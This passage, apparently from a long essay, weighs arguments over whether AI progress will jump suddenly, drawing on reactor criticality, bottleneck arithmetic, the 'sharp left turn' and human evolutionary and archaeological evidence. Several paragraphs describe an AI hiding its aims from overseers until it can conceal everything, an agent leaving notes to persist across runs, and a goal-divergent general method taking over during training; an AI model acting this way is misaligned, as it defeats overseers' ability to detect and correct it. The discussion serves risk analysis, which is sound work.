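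| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.26 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.10 |

If you extend the last column to zero, you find that the reactor will go critical at about 13 inches. The count also takes longer to settle after each step as the reactor nears that threshold. The equivalent signs in AI would be that each advance leads to more follow-on advances than the last one, and that these take longer to die away.

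This measurement would be much harder to take for AI because, as Yudkowsky noted in 2008, discoveries are all different and have no common unit. Even if researchers estimated *k* at 0.97, give or take 0.05, each improvement would lead to about 12 in total at the low end and to an unlimited number at the high end. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also concludes that, near the border, rough measurements can hardly distinguish growth that explodes from growth that doesn't.

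### One weak skill among strong ones

An AI's usefulness can jump without a feedback loop if one weak skill was holding it back. Suppose a job takes six skills, each scored from 0 to 1, and the AI's usefulness is the product of the six scores. If five scores are 0.9 and the sixth is 0.1, the product is 0.06, so the system is almost useless despite being excellent at nearly everything. If the sixth score rises to 0.9, the product rises to 0.53, which makes the system nine times as useful.

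*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes an older version of this idea, in which general intelligence is "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". Yudkowsky and Soares think there could be a dozen candidates for the missing piece, including better long-term memory and the ability to keep learning after training.

The example works only because the scores multiply. If usefulness were the average of the six scores, the same repair would raise it from 0.77 to 0.90, and few people would notice a jump. Multiplying is reasonable for a long project that fails if any part fails, but less so for work that people can divide up, because a person can do the part that the AI does badly. AI Impacts gives the example of cars. Drivers have used computers for navigation for years, so navigation won't improve suddenly when cars drive themselves. But people can't always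 fill the gap. If a computer reacts very quickly but drives unsafely, a human driver can't make use of its quick reactions.

Multiplication produces a jump only if the missing skill itself improves quickly. If the sixth skill improves by 0.1 a year for eight years, usefulness rises in a straight line, by about 0.06 a year.

The DeepMind researchers who divided Soares's hypothesis into claims suggested several ways this could happen. In each, the system gains one ability when the others are already in place, which is called an overhang. One such ability is situational awareness, the system's understanding of its own place in the world and of how people train and use it. For example, an agent that already writes good code might realize that it is a program with a time limit, and start leaving notes so that a later run can continue its work.

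Another possible cause of a sudden jump is the right prompt. A language model may do badly on a kind of puzzle until someone shows it a few worked examples. The network itself doesn't change, so alignment methods that work by adjusting the network play no part in the improvement. A prompt might even teach the model to reason more efficiently, so that it could do a week's thinking with the computing power it used to need for a day's. However, people try enormous numbers of prompts, so a simple one that greatly improved the model's abilities would probably be found quickly.

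Finally, the researchers suggest that a system could find a better way to use low-quality data. It might have seen thousands of confused forum posts about repairing engines and learned little from them. If it became able to tell which posters knew what they were talking about, it could learn a lot from the same posts.

In all these cases, an observer would see high scores on separate skills and poor results on whole jobs. That gap is a warning, but the observer couldn't tell from it how many repairs remain. If two of the six skills are at 0.1, usefulness starts at 0.007. The first repair raises it to 0.06, which still looks like failure, and the second raises it to 0.53. Someone judging the first repair by its results would probably conclude that it hadn't mattered much.

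### Whether developers would fix the weak skill first

One objection is that developers look for weaknesses like these. In the example, raising the weak skill by 0.1 adds nine times as much usefulness as raising a strong one by the same amount, so sensible developers would have worked on it long before the others reached 0.9, and usefulness would have grown gradually.

AI Impacts illustrates this with guns. Suppose guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and would become a hundred times more useful at just over 500. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Speed might jump when they succeeded, but the guns would also cost far more, so buyers would see no great jump in value for money. AI Impacts thinks nuclear weapons fit this pattern, because explosive power per kilogram jumped but cost-effectiveness did not obviously do so. It calls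 the argument theoretical and isn't sure how well supported it is.

In a written discussion of one of his essays, Christiano said he expects an incredibly intelligent AI to be preceded by one that is slightly worse and nearly as powerful (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky replied that an earlier system with 19 of the 20 crucial insights need not have 95 percent of the ability. He pointed out that the nuclear pile in Chicago was almost critical an hour before it became critical, and that the Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower.

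The arithmetic is compatible with both views. A system with the sixth skill at 0.1 is one-ninth as useful as the final system, as Yudkowsky would expect. A system with that skill at 0.8 is eight-ninths as useful, which is the sort of predecessor Christiano has in mind. They disagree about whether developers will spend years raising the skill from 0.1 to 0.8 or skip most of that range.

In a follow-up discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Christiano gave two reasons to expect the change to take years. New technology usually takes a lot of work, and larger rewards attract more people to do that work. A small idea is less likely to produce a big improvement in an area that many people have already searched. He thought the Wright brothers could get ahead partly because early aeroplanes were worth so little that few others competed to build them.

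Bensinger answered that even in a perfectly efficient market, investors can only pay to remove bottlenecks they know about, and the important facts may be hard to find. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that if discoveries with immediate large effects are rare in other fields, there is probably some reason for it, even if nobody knows what it is, and that reason may well apply to AI. His starting estimate was about 5 percent, and he saw no particular feature of AI that should change it much. Bensinger thought the example of humans should change it. General intelligence has already transformed the world once, so he considered the record of ordinary inventions a poor guide.

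The history of chatbots offers evidence for both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares note that researchers invented the architecture behind them in 2017 and that it matured in 2022. That delay supports the view that important pieces can go unappreciated for years. But people gradually improved the architecture throughout that time. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that researchers can plot graphs on which it gives only a modest advantage over its competitors.

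I think the strength of the objection depends mostly on whether people already know about the weakness. The objection is strong against a bottleneck that everyone can see and that can be fixed with effort. Everyone can see that long-term memory is poor, so it is unlikely to produce a surprise unless the solution comes all at once. The objection has little force against a weakness that nobody has identified, but nobody can offer much evidence that such a weakness exists.

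Overseers might also miss the warning because the AI conceals its aims. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to hide only 95 percent of what its actions mean would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to be caught. Once it was certain it could hide everything, it might act, and its overseers would see a complete change in behaviour after a small change in ability. This argument assumes that the AI already has aims it wants to hide, and it is not evidence that the AI's abilities would jump.

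### A general method that takes over

The change could also happen inside a network during training. A 2023 review of Soares's post, *Sharp Left Turn*, describes a network trained by reinforcement, meaning that it is rewarded for success at a task. The network starts as a loose collection of algorithms and rules of thumb that together more or less pursue some goals. Training strengthens whichever parts help most. Parts that are better at achieving long-term goals tend to gain influence, and the whole network behaves more and more like them. The reviewer thinks these parts could take over gradually, or in a way that resembles "grokking", in which a network that has long since fitted its training examples suddenly starts to do well on new ones.

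A simple model shows how steady training could let a general method rapidly take over from a patchwork of tricks. The figures are illustrative, since the reviewer gives none. Suppose the general method initially handles one problem for every thousand that the patchwork handles, and each round of training doubles this ratio. The general method solves 95 percent of the familiar problems it handles and 90 percent of the unfamiliar ones, while the patchwork solves 90 percent of its familiar problems and none of its unfamiliar ones.

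| Training rounds | Handled by the general method | Familiar problems solved | Unfamiliar problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 90.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3% | 90.2% | 3% |
| 10 | 51% | 92.5% | 46% |
| 15 | 97% | 94.9% | 87% |

The ratio doubles in every round, so training never speeds up. But the general method gains only 3 percentage points in the first five rounds and 48 in the next five. Testing only familiar problems would show a slow climb from 90 to 95 percent, while testing unfamiliar ones would show the system going from very poor to excellent in ten rounds, with a small sign of improvement at round five. If researchers could identify the general method inside the network, they could measure the ratio and predict from the start that the method would take over.

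For this to happen in a real system, the network has to contain an early form of the general method that is useful enough for training to strengthen. The general method also has to compete with the patchwork, for instance because only one of them can control what the network does next. If they could work side by side, the patchwork might continue to handle the familiar problems indefinitely.

The patchwork also has to leave enough mistakes for the general method to correct. In a parable from Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, some creatures evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, then the ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually their special cases cover almost everything they meet, and an ability to add in general would bring them no advantage. A network with a good enough patchwork could get stuck in the same way. Broader training would make this less likely, because it is harder to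 cover a wide range of problems with special cases.

The reviewer's main concern is that the general method may have different goals from the patchwork. Training favours the general method because it performs better, and nothing in that process requires it to have the same goals. The reviewer offers these ideas as intuitions and admits to not having worked on the problem or understanding it well. The reviewer describes a possible mechanism but gives no evidence that large networks work this way.

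### Where the thresholds might lie

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI will probably cross critical thresholds. Their main evidence is that human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and otherwise very similar, yet only humans have been to the Moon. They don't claim to know what made the difference. It may have been communication, abstract thought, a mixture of things that each had to be good enough, or something that nobody has considered.

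They also don't know how far AI is from a threshold of its own. They say that another threefold or fourfold increase in size might be enough, or that it might take a new architecture and a decade of research. AI systems may not share the human thresholds at all, because they have had some knowledge of language and science from the beginning.

The growth of OpenAI's models counts against a simple threshold in size. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. That is more than a thousandfold increase in four years, equivalent to repeating the increase in brain size from chimpanzees to humans five or six times. The models became much more capable, but none of these steps produced a gap in ability like the one between the two species. AI Impacts also argues that if extra hardware brought disproportionately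 large gains, developers would already be using as much of it as they could, rather than leaving those gains until the end.

Their book's conclusion doesn't depend on any of this, because it requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people.

The comparison with Chicago is also awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, because Fermi had a precise theory and could use it to predict the threshold to within one layer of the pile. As a commenter on the 2008 essay pointed out, Yudkowsky had no comparable model of AI, so the story showed only that a sudden change was plausible. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nobody understands AI nearly as well as Fermi understood the pile, but they draw the opposite lesson. In a dialogue in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, one character says that people should be more worried if scientists can't calculate where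 an explosion would begin. That is a good reason for caution if there are other grounds to expect an explosion. In the dialogue there are, because the bricks already grow warmer when people stack them together, and every available model of the warming has a critical point.

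## What the human record shows

Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence for thresholds is a comparison of humans and chimpanzees, whose last common ancestor lived five to seven million years ago. The comparison shows how large the difference is now, but not how it arose. Hominins, the species on the human side of the split, left skulls and tools from much of the time since. Whether the change looks smooth or sudden depends on what researchers measure.

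### Brain size and neurons

Hominin brains roughly tripled in about three million years, from around 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus*, a group of African hominins that walked upright, to around 1,350 in people today. At 25 years per generation, that took 120,000 generations, and brains grew by an average of less than a hundredth of a cubic centimetre in each.

Hominin brains grew fairly gradually. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, reviews evidence that brains grew within species as well as from one genus to the next, so bigger brains did not arrive only with new species. The rate of growth differed between species. Brain organization may have changed less evenly. Some frontal-lobe features of later humans appear only after 1.7 million years ago, and features like those of living people appear in the Middle Pleistocene, roughly 770,000 to 130,000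 years ago.

Brains of the same weight can have very different numbers of neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2009) used this method on the brains of four men aged 50 to 71 and found an average of 86 billion neurons, about the number expected for a primate brain of that size. A rodent brain with as many neurons would weigh more than 30 kilograms.

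Four brains is a small sample, but the gap between primates and rodents is far larger than any plausible difference between people. The finding makes it unlikely that humans owe their abilities to having more neurons than expected for a primate brain of that size. It doesn't show whether the wiring changed, because the method destroys the connections between neurons.

### Apes and small children

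Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) tested whether people are simply more intelligent than apes in every way, in which case even small children might do better than apes on all kinds of problem. They gave physical and social tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that would work. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and learning a solution by watching someone use it.

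The children and the chimpanzees both got roughly 70 percent of the physical tasks right. On the social tasks, the children got about three-quarters right and both species of ape got about a third. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have specialized social skills that appear early and let children learn what their group knows.

David Leavens and colleagues later objected that the comparison was unfair because the children had grown up in human families and were dealing with their own species, while the apes had lived in very different conditions and were dealing with another species. These differences could explain part of the social gap, but they also make the chimpanzees' equal score on the physical tasks more impressive. The study did not cover adults, who would easily beat chimpanzees at physical problems. The results suggest that much of this adult advantage comes from what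 humans learn as children grow up.

### Three million years of stone tools

Much of what people learn in those years comes from cumulative culture, which is knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. Archaeologists rely mostly on stone tools to find out when it began, since little else survives from the whole period.

In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the different steps that went into making each kind of tool, using a list of 33 that includes heating the stone, preparing its edge and striking it with a soft hammer. To estimate what toolmakers could manage without cumulative culture, they used tools made by other primates, by inexperienced people in experiments and by random flaking. Those tools took one to six steps.

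The table's range for the earliest period comes from Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*, and the ranges for the two later periods come from Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

| Years ago | Steps per tool | Length in generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3 million to 1.8 million | 2–4 | 60,000 |
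| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 4–7 | 48,000 |
| Since 600,000 | 5–18 | 24,000 |

By this measure, for more than 100,000 generations hominins made little or nothing that was clearly beyond a novice working alone. Their most elaborate tools then began to exceed that level by a growing margin. This change was rapid only by archaeological standards. The upper end of the range rose by 11 steps in 24,000 generations, an average of one step every 55,000 years, which was too slow for any toolmaker to notice.

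The kink also seems to be older than our species. Neanderthals, close relatives of modern humans who died out about 40,000 years ago, made tools in nine to 13 steps, and some of their tools were more complex than those modern humans made at the time. Cumulative culture may therefore go back to a shared ancestor.

The date when cumulative culture began is less certain than the shape of the trend. In *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, an earlier analysis of 1,197 collections of tools, Paige (2022) concluded that hominins were relying on cumulative culture by about two million years ago, because their tools had by then become more complex than random flaking would produce. He also looked for a speed-up. The best-supported dates for one fell within the last million years, but they were sensitive to dating errors and to the large number of recent sites. The estimate for the start of cumulative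 culture therefore moved by 1.4 million years, or 56,000 generations, between two studies that share an author.

Sampling may account for some of the kink too. Elaborate methods are rare, so a period with more sites is more likely to include one. *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* (Paige and Perreault, 2023) describes 62 separate toolmaking sequences from 100 sites, most of them only a few thousand years old. It has no data from Asia, South America or West Africa.

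Wood, rope and hide rarely survive, which leaves a bigger gap in the record. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* compares archaeologists to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. If hominins were weaving nets a million years ago, almost no trace of the nets would remain.

Other measures of complexity suggest a more gradual change. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* counts nested levels of action, as when someone prepares an edge in order to strike it in order to remove a flake. The Oldowan, the oldest widespread style of toolmaking, has four levels, and the late Acheulean, a later style best known for hand-axes, has six. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* ranks chimpanzees lowest in nesting depth, the Oldowan in the middle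 and the Acheulean highest, with a good deal of overlap between chimpanzees and the Oldowan. However, Oldowan sequences followed more separate rules than Acheulean ones.

### Was there a late revolution?

Many researchers have placed the decisive change much later, between about 70,000 and 50,000 years ago, when sophisticated objects became much more common. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* lists abilities that these researchers think appeared then, including full language, long-range planning and abstract thought. A change that large within a few hundred generations would be the most sudden in the record.

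Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued against the view that modern human behaviour appeared suddenly in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000). They argued that this view came from looking mainly at Europe, where modern humans arrived late and brought their culture with them. They pointed to blades, bone tools, pigments, fishing and long-distance exchange at African sites tens of thousands of years older. These appeared at different times and places, which suggested that people assembled modern behaviour piece by piece.

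A newer list makes it possible to check this. Colagè and d’Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, dated 103 practices to the time when each became established, from stone hammers to eyed needles and burial. Dividing their counts by the length of each period gives a rate of innovation:

| Thousands of years ago | New practices | Per 1,000 generations |
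| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,300–2,000 | 11 | 0.2 |
| 2,000–600 | 7 | 0.1 |
| 600–400 | 7 | 0.9 |
| 400–300 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 300–200 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 200–100 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 100–50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 50–0 | 27 | 13.5 |

The rate more than quadrupled about 100,000 years ago and barely changed 50,000 years ago. This fits McBrearty and Brooks and suggests that the speed-up began thousands of generations before the supposed revolution.

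The individual dates are more clustered than they appear in the table. Twenty of the practices date from between 80,000 and 64,000 years ago, only three from the next 19,000 years or so, and then 17 from between 45,000 and 40,000 years ago, a span of 200 generations. But seven of those 17 are kinds of picture or carving, which might be counted as one or two practices in a coarser list. The dates are also round numbers, and a few unusually rich sites can make several practices seem to start together.

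Colagè and d'Errico tested whether poor preservation could explain the order in which the practices appear. They scored each practice on how well it survives, how continuous its record is, how often it turns up and how easily archaeologists can detect it. None of the scores significantly predicted a practice's age, and together they explained about 3 percent of the variation in age. This is reassuring about the practices on the list, but the test can't correct for practices that left no trace.

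Some evidence still supports a fast change after 50,000 years ago. *Rapid Increase in Production of Symbolic Artifacts after 45,000 Years Ago* (Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, 2024) examined how often "symbolic" objects turn up and found a sharp rise that remains after correcting for the greater loss of older material. This doesn't contradict the table, because a practice can begin long before it is common. People may have worn beads for 100,000 years before some change, such as larger or better-connected populations, led them to make far more.

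More beads do not necessarily mean better minds. Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes, whose work on living foragers in Africa is the basis of *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, points out that people with fully modern minds may leave very little symbolic material behind, because they move often and use materials that rot. *Symbolism Without Symbols* (2026) goes further and calls the inference from ornaments to symbolic thought unsound. If these arguments are right, even a sharp upturn in the number of objects could reflect a change in habits rather than ability.

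The largest changes in what people can do came later still. Farming began about 12,000 years (480 generations) ago, and steam-powered industry about ten generations ago. Brains didn't grow noticeably in either period. Most of the growth in brain size, the smoothest measure, came before the steepest measures began to rise.

### How better copying could cause a kink

Cultural progress could speed up without any sudden change in brains if people became slightly better at copying each other. If each person who has a skill passes it to one other person with probability *k*, the skill lasts on average for 1/(1 − *k*) holders, including its inventor. That is ten holders when *k* is 90 percent and 20 when it is 95 percent. Halving the errors therefore doubles the time in which someone might improve the skill or combine it with another.

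Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated how practices build up in a population. The population starts with two simple practices and can discover up to eight more. In each of 5,000 events, it invents a simple practice, combines two that it has, modifies one or loses one. Lewis and Laland varied the share of events that were losses from 0.2 to 0.7, assuming that better copying means fewer losses.

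Culture sometimes disappeared when the loss rate was above 0.5. At 0.5 a little culture accumulated, and at 0.4 the population's practices became much more numerous, complex and useful. The loss rate alone explained 75 percent of the variation in an overall measure of cumulative culture. The rate of combination explained 30 percent, and the rate of entirely new invention had no significant effect.

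The threshold's position follows almost directly from how the model works. Three kinds of event add a practice and one removes one, so at a loss rate of *L* the population gains an average of 1 − 2*L* practices per event. At 0.6 it loses 0.2 per event until nothing is left. At 0.4 it gains 0.2 per event, or about 1,000 over the whole run. A small change in *L* near 0.5 therefore determines whether the population ends up with almost no culture or a great deal.

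The figure of 0.5 is a balance between losses and gains, not a level of copying accuracy that biologists could measure in an animal. Lewis and Laland note that nobody had measured copying accuracy across species. The model shows that a modest improvement in copying is enough to produce a kink, but it doesn't show that this happened in hominins.

Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee runaway growth either. Lewis and Laland let events come faster as practices accumulated, and compared two populations with the same loss rate of 0.4. The number of practices grew exponentially in the population that relied more on combining and modifying them, but levelled off in the one that relied more on new invention.

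Evolution rarely produced better copying, even though it seems so valuable. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, a simulation in which brains and learning evolve together, offers a possible reason. When social learning was already widespread, large brains and heavy reliance on copying evolved in many conditions once copying fidelity passed about 85 percent. When most individuals started out learning alone, fidelity had to be close to 100 percent. Copying brings little benefit when nobody nearby knows much, so a species has to get through a stage in which more social learning lowers its fitness. The result may be exaggerated, because the simulation was deliberately set up to favour individual learning.

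Experiments with people support the general idea. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews studies in which each participant passes the next a paper aeroplane, a basket or the solution to a problem. Improvements accumulate more readily when participants can teach or talk to each other, and when groups are larger or only partly connected.

### Tasmania and the effect of numbers

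Joseph Henrich used Tasmania to argue in 2004 that a population can also fall back below the threshold. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Thousands of years later, its people stopped making bone tools and catching fish. When Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits anthropologists have recorded.

In Henrich's model, everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, by an amount α that is larger for harder skills. But copies vary, with a spread of β, and a lucky learner occasionally does better than the teacher. The more learners there are, the better the luckiest one is likely to be. Average skill changes in each generation by

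−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*),

where *N* is the number of learners. If α is eight times β, the skill improves only in populations above about 1,700. If it is nine times β, the population has to exceed about 4,500. A slightly harder skill needs a much larger population, so a group that shrinks or loses contact with its neighbours could keep its simple skills and lose its difficult ones.

The archaeologist Dwight Read replied that foragers make complicated tools when their environment demands them, and that Tasmanians may have had little use for what they gave up. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued more broadly that the evidence doesn't support population size as an explanation for changes in cultural complexity. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* adds that the results of models linking the two depend on how complexity is defined. Population size has much less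 effect if complexity means the number of interdependent parts rather than how hard something is to copy accurately.

One part of the record does fit Henrich's distinction between simple and difficult skills. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in time between African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that hominins ever lost the ability to make stone tools. Their populations were probably small and scattered, but Oldowan flaking is easy enough that they could have kept the skill, or lost it and reinvented it without leaving a visible gap.

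### Cumulative culture in other animals

Recent experiments have made it harder to maintain that only humans have any cumulative culture. If that were true, a threshold would be the obvious explanation. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a two-step puzzle box that none of them solved alone, even with many days of access. Some bees learned to solve it from a trained demonstrator. In the same year, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees a box that none of them opened in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned to open it. Both species can learn from others what they don't work out for themselves, though in both experiments humans came up with the solution.

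Improvement over several rounds of copying also occurs in animals. In *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate*, each baboon in a chain had to reproduce patterns that the previous one had made on a touchscreen. Accuracy increased along the chain, and the patterns became more regular. Homing pigeons find shorter routes when researchers repeatedly replace the experienced member of a pair with a naive one. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduced this in very simple simulated navigators, which suggests such improvement doesn't need much intelligence.

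Pigeons, however, can only improve their route home until it is a straight line. Researchers distinguish this kind of accumulation, which makes better use of something already discovered, from a second kind, which keeps bringing in new parts of nature and has no obvious end point. People did the second kind when they added fire, then glue, then poison to their hunting.

Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024) that the central difference between human culture and that of other species is that human culture is open-ended. Leafcutter ants have passed fungus from colony to colony for millions of years, and the crop is now quite different from its wild relatives. But other species accumulate changes only up to a limit, while humans keep finding more to add. Morgan and Feldman suggest that people can do this because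 they can represent and pass on long sequences of instructions with steps nested inside steps.

On this account, there could still have been a sharp change in how far a lineage could advance, though not in how fast it advanced. A lineage that had just lost its limit would look much like its neighbours for a long time, because all of them would still be far below the level at which the others stop.

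### The limits of a single case

All these measurements concern one lineage. Neanderthals probably inherited their cumulative culture from the ancestor they shared with us, so they are not an independent second case. With one example, researchers can't tell which of its features were necessary. Brains, hands, diet, group size, fire and language changed over overlapping periods, and Key describes many of them as causing each other in feedback loops. Several of these proposed loops rest on what he calls logical conjecture.

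The human record is also subject to a selection effect. Any species that studies its own origins has already developed science, whether half of all toolmaking species do so or only one in a billion. Human success is therefore poor evidence about how easy it is to develop science, and the failure of other apes to do so is better evidence. The pace of human development may also be unrepresentative, because if two species start out together, the faster one will be the first to study its origins.

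## What human evolution implies for AI

Soares and Yudkowsky can accept almost everything in the fossil and archaeological record and still make their argument, because they rely mainly on the outcome of human evolution. One lineage of apes went from chipping flint to building nuclear reactors, and no other animal came close. Humans are also the only known case of general intelligence appearing, so it is natural to ask whether AI will follow the same course.

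Yudkowsky explained the argument in 2021, in comments on an essay by Christiano. He wrote that people built nuclear reactors with brains that had evolved for other problems, and Soares later made the same point about the Moon landing. Inventions like writing and science helped, but they required no new brain tissue.

Yudkowsky then argues that natural selection, which works by adding genes, can't have added very many since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans gained a huge range of abilities in that time. He concludes that some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain must bring most of these abilities at once, even though everything already in that brain was there because it helped with a chimpanzee-like life. If one design exists in which a small change has such wide effects, AI developers could come across another.

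People exist, so it is hard to dispute that such designs are possible, but it is much less clear that developers will reach one abruptly. Yudkowsky accepts that the curve should look somewhat different for developers who aim at generality, which natural selection never did. He thought GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board and Atari games, were already more general than an animal at a similar stage, but in a shallow way.

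### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* became an influential reply. He is a gradualist only by comparison with Yudkowsky. Scott Alexander's account of their debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Christiano argues that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution wasn't selecting them to be good at it. A chimpanzee that remembered more of what its elders knew would have gained little, given the way chimpanzees live. Simple changes might have made the species much better at accumulating culture, but selection did not favour them. When circumstances changed and accumulating culture became more useful, selection could suddenly start to favour such changes, and progress could be very quick.

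Natural selection also can't favour a trait for benefits that will only appear a thousand generations later. And it acts mostly on individuals, while much of the benefit of knowledge goes to the group. A woman who teaches her neighbours to make fish hooks helps the whole band, but gives her own children little advantage over everyone else's.

Developers, by contrast, care about usefulness throughout. If an ability would make AI much more useful, they will try to add it as early as they can, starting with a crude version. Christiano's general rule is that whatever a process optimizes tends to change smoothly, while everything else can change very fast. Evolution was optimizing fitness rather than technology, so technology could change very fast.

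He also puts a limit on how much the human case can support the view that intelligence is lumpy, meaning that ability tends to jump whatever process produces it. Even if lumpiness would have made the human jump certain, the jump could also have happened without it, in the way Christiano describes, with some probability *p*. Seeing the jump therefore multiplies the odds of lumpiness by at most 1/*p*. If *p* is one-half, the odds at most double, so a 20 percent chance of lumpiness becomes at most 33 percent. If *p* is one in twenty, it becomes at most 83 percent.

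So the argument depends on how likely Christiano's story was before anyone used it to explain the jump. Yudkowsky answers that theories which explain away the few awkward data points often deserve a low prior probability. He also calls the reasoning an argument from ignorance, in which someone claims that circumstances were different for evolution and then returns to smooth progress as the default, without working out what the curve for AI would look like.

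The complaint about the missing curve is fair, but biologists already had good reasons to think that selection lacks foresight and acts mainly on individuals. Christiano therefore didn't invent his explanation just to excuse the data, and *p* should stay well above one in twenty.

A reader of Christiano's essay raised the harder case of John von Neumann, a mathematician whose brain was roughly ordinary in size but who was far better at making technology than most people, even though the same selection produced both. Christiano replied that his argument still applies to differences between people, though less strongly, since evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability. He then drew an analogy with running, where the spread of finishing times in one half-marathon implied that being as exceptional as von Neumann would correspond to going about 50 percent faster. He looked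 up how long several successive 50 percent increases in the land speed record had taken. They took less time than he expected, and he said the analogy seemed to undermine his own point.

### Whether developers will overlook things too

Christiano's argument depends on evolution having missed easy improvements that AI developers would not miss. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo (2020) put the probability at 50 percent that there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He put the probability at only 30 percent that humans will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AI systems. If the two were independent, the probability of both would be 15 percent.

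On evolution, Ngo compared three possible explanations for why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching. He stressed that his figures were very rough.

| Main reason other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's credence | What it would suggest about AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It isn't very useful without near-human general and social skills | 40% | An ability's value can rise abruptly |
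| Selection didn't favour it directly | 45% | Progress can be smoother if developers aim at the right thing |
| It is too complex to evolve without those other skills | 15% | Some skills can arrive quickly once others are in place |

The 40 percent rests partly on Lewis and Laland's result that a small improvement in copying lets far more culture build up. Culture might also become much more useful in larger groups. The 45 percent is for Christiano's explanation, which Ngo supports by pointing out that a speaker needs a listener and listeners need some protection against lies. He has doubts because many kinds of altruism overcame similar barriers by starting among relatives. If chimpanzees can manage those kinds of altruism, it is strange that they never developed a simple culture that would have been even more useful. But he could also imagine a few thousand years of determined breeding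 giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

Ngo points out that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple networks. He also suspects that nobody would have predicted huge gains from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example of it.

Overlooked ideas may also cause bigger jumps in AI than elsewhere, because computing power keeps growing while an idea goes undiscovered. Suppose an idea doubles what each unit of computing power can achieve. A laboratory that finds it with 100 units gains the equivalent of 100 more, but one that finds it later with 10,000 units gains the equivalent of 10,000 more. If ideas mainly replace computing power, growth in hardware makes progress smoother instead. Ngo's best guess in 2020 was that AI had moved away from this case and towards the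 one where ideas multiply the effect of computing power.

Developers may also know what they want but be unable to train for it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text and hoped that useful skills would follow. If the most important abilities keep emerging as by-products, training resembles evolution in the respect that matters to Christiano, whatever developers intend.

Shah thought that Ngo's talk of oversights missed the point. He imagined a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late, to understand general relativity, and learns it quickly because they already know so much physics. Anyone who measured only the student's algebra would see a sharp jump, but it would be odd to say that the student had overlooked algebra for years, since they were trying to learn physics. Similarly, evolution was selecting for reproduction, while AI developers will select for intelligence. Even if people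 were as poor at optimization as evolution, Shah would expect continuous progress as long as they kept judging AI systems by their usefulness.

He also thought Ngo's evolutionary question supported the opposite conclusion, a fast takeoff, because if simple changes with enormous effects exist, developers might stumble on one. Ngo clarified his question by asking whether monkeys would progress much more smoothly than humans did if you always bred the ones that seemed closest to building a technological civilization. Shah thought they would, and Ngo leaned slightly towards no.

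Nobody can run that experiment, but which argument is more convincing depends on the process one has in mind. Shah is more convincing about the industry as a whole, because developers compare finished models on useful work and drop the ones that do badly, however they trained them. Ngo is more convincing about a single training run, where the training signal may have little to do with the skill that turns out to matter. Christiano had already accepted that abilities can change abruptly within a run, so the remaining disagreement is about how much can change before developers next test the system. Ngo ended up only slightly more favourable to a very fast takeoff, and called Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing.

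### Learning that died with the learner

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) explains the human jump more specifically and draws a stronger conclusion from it. The essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work.

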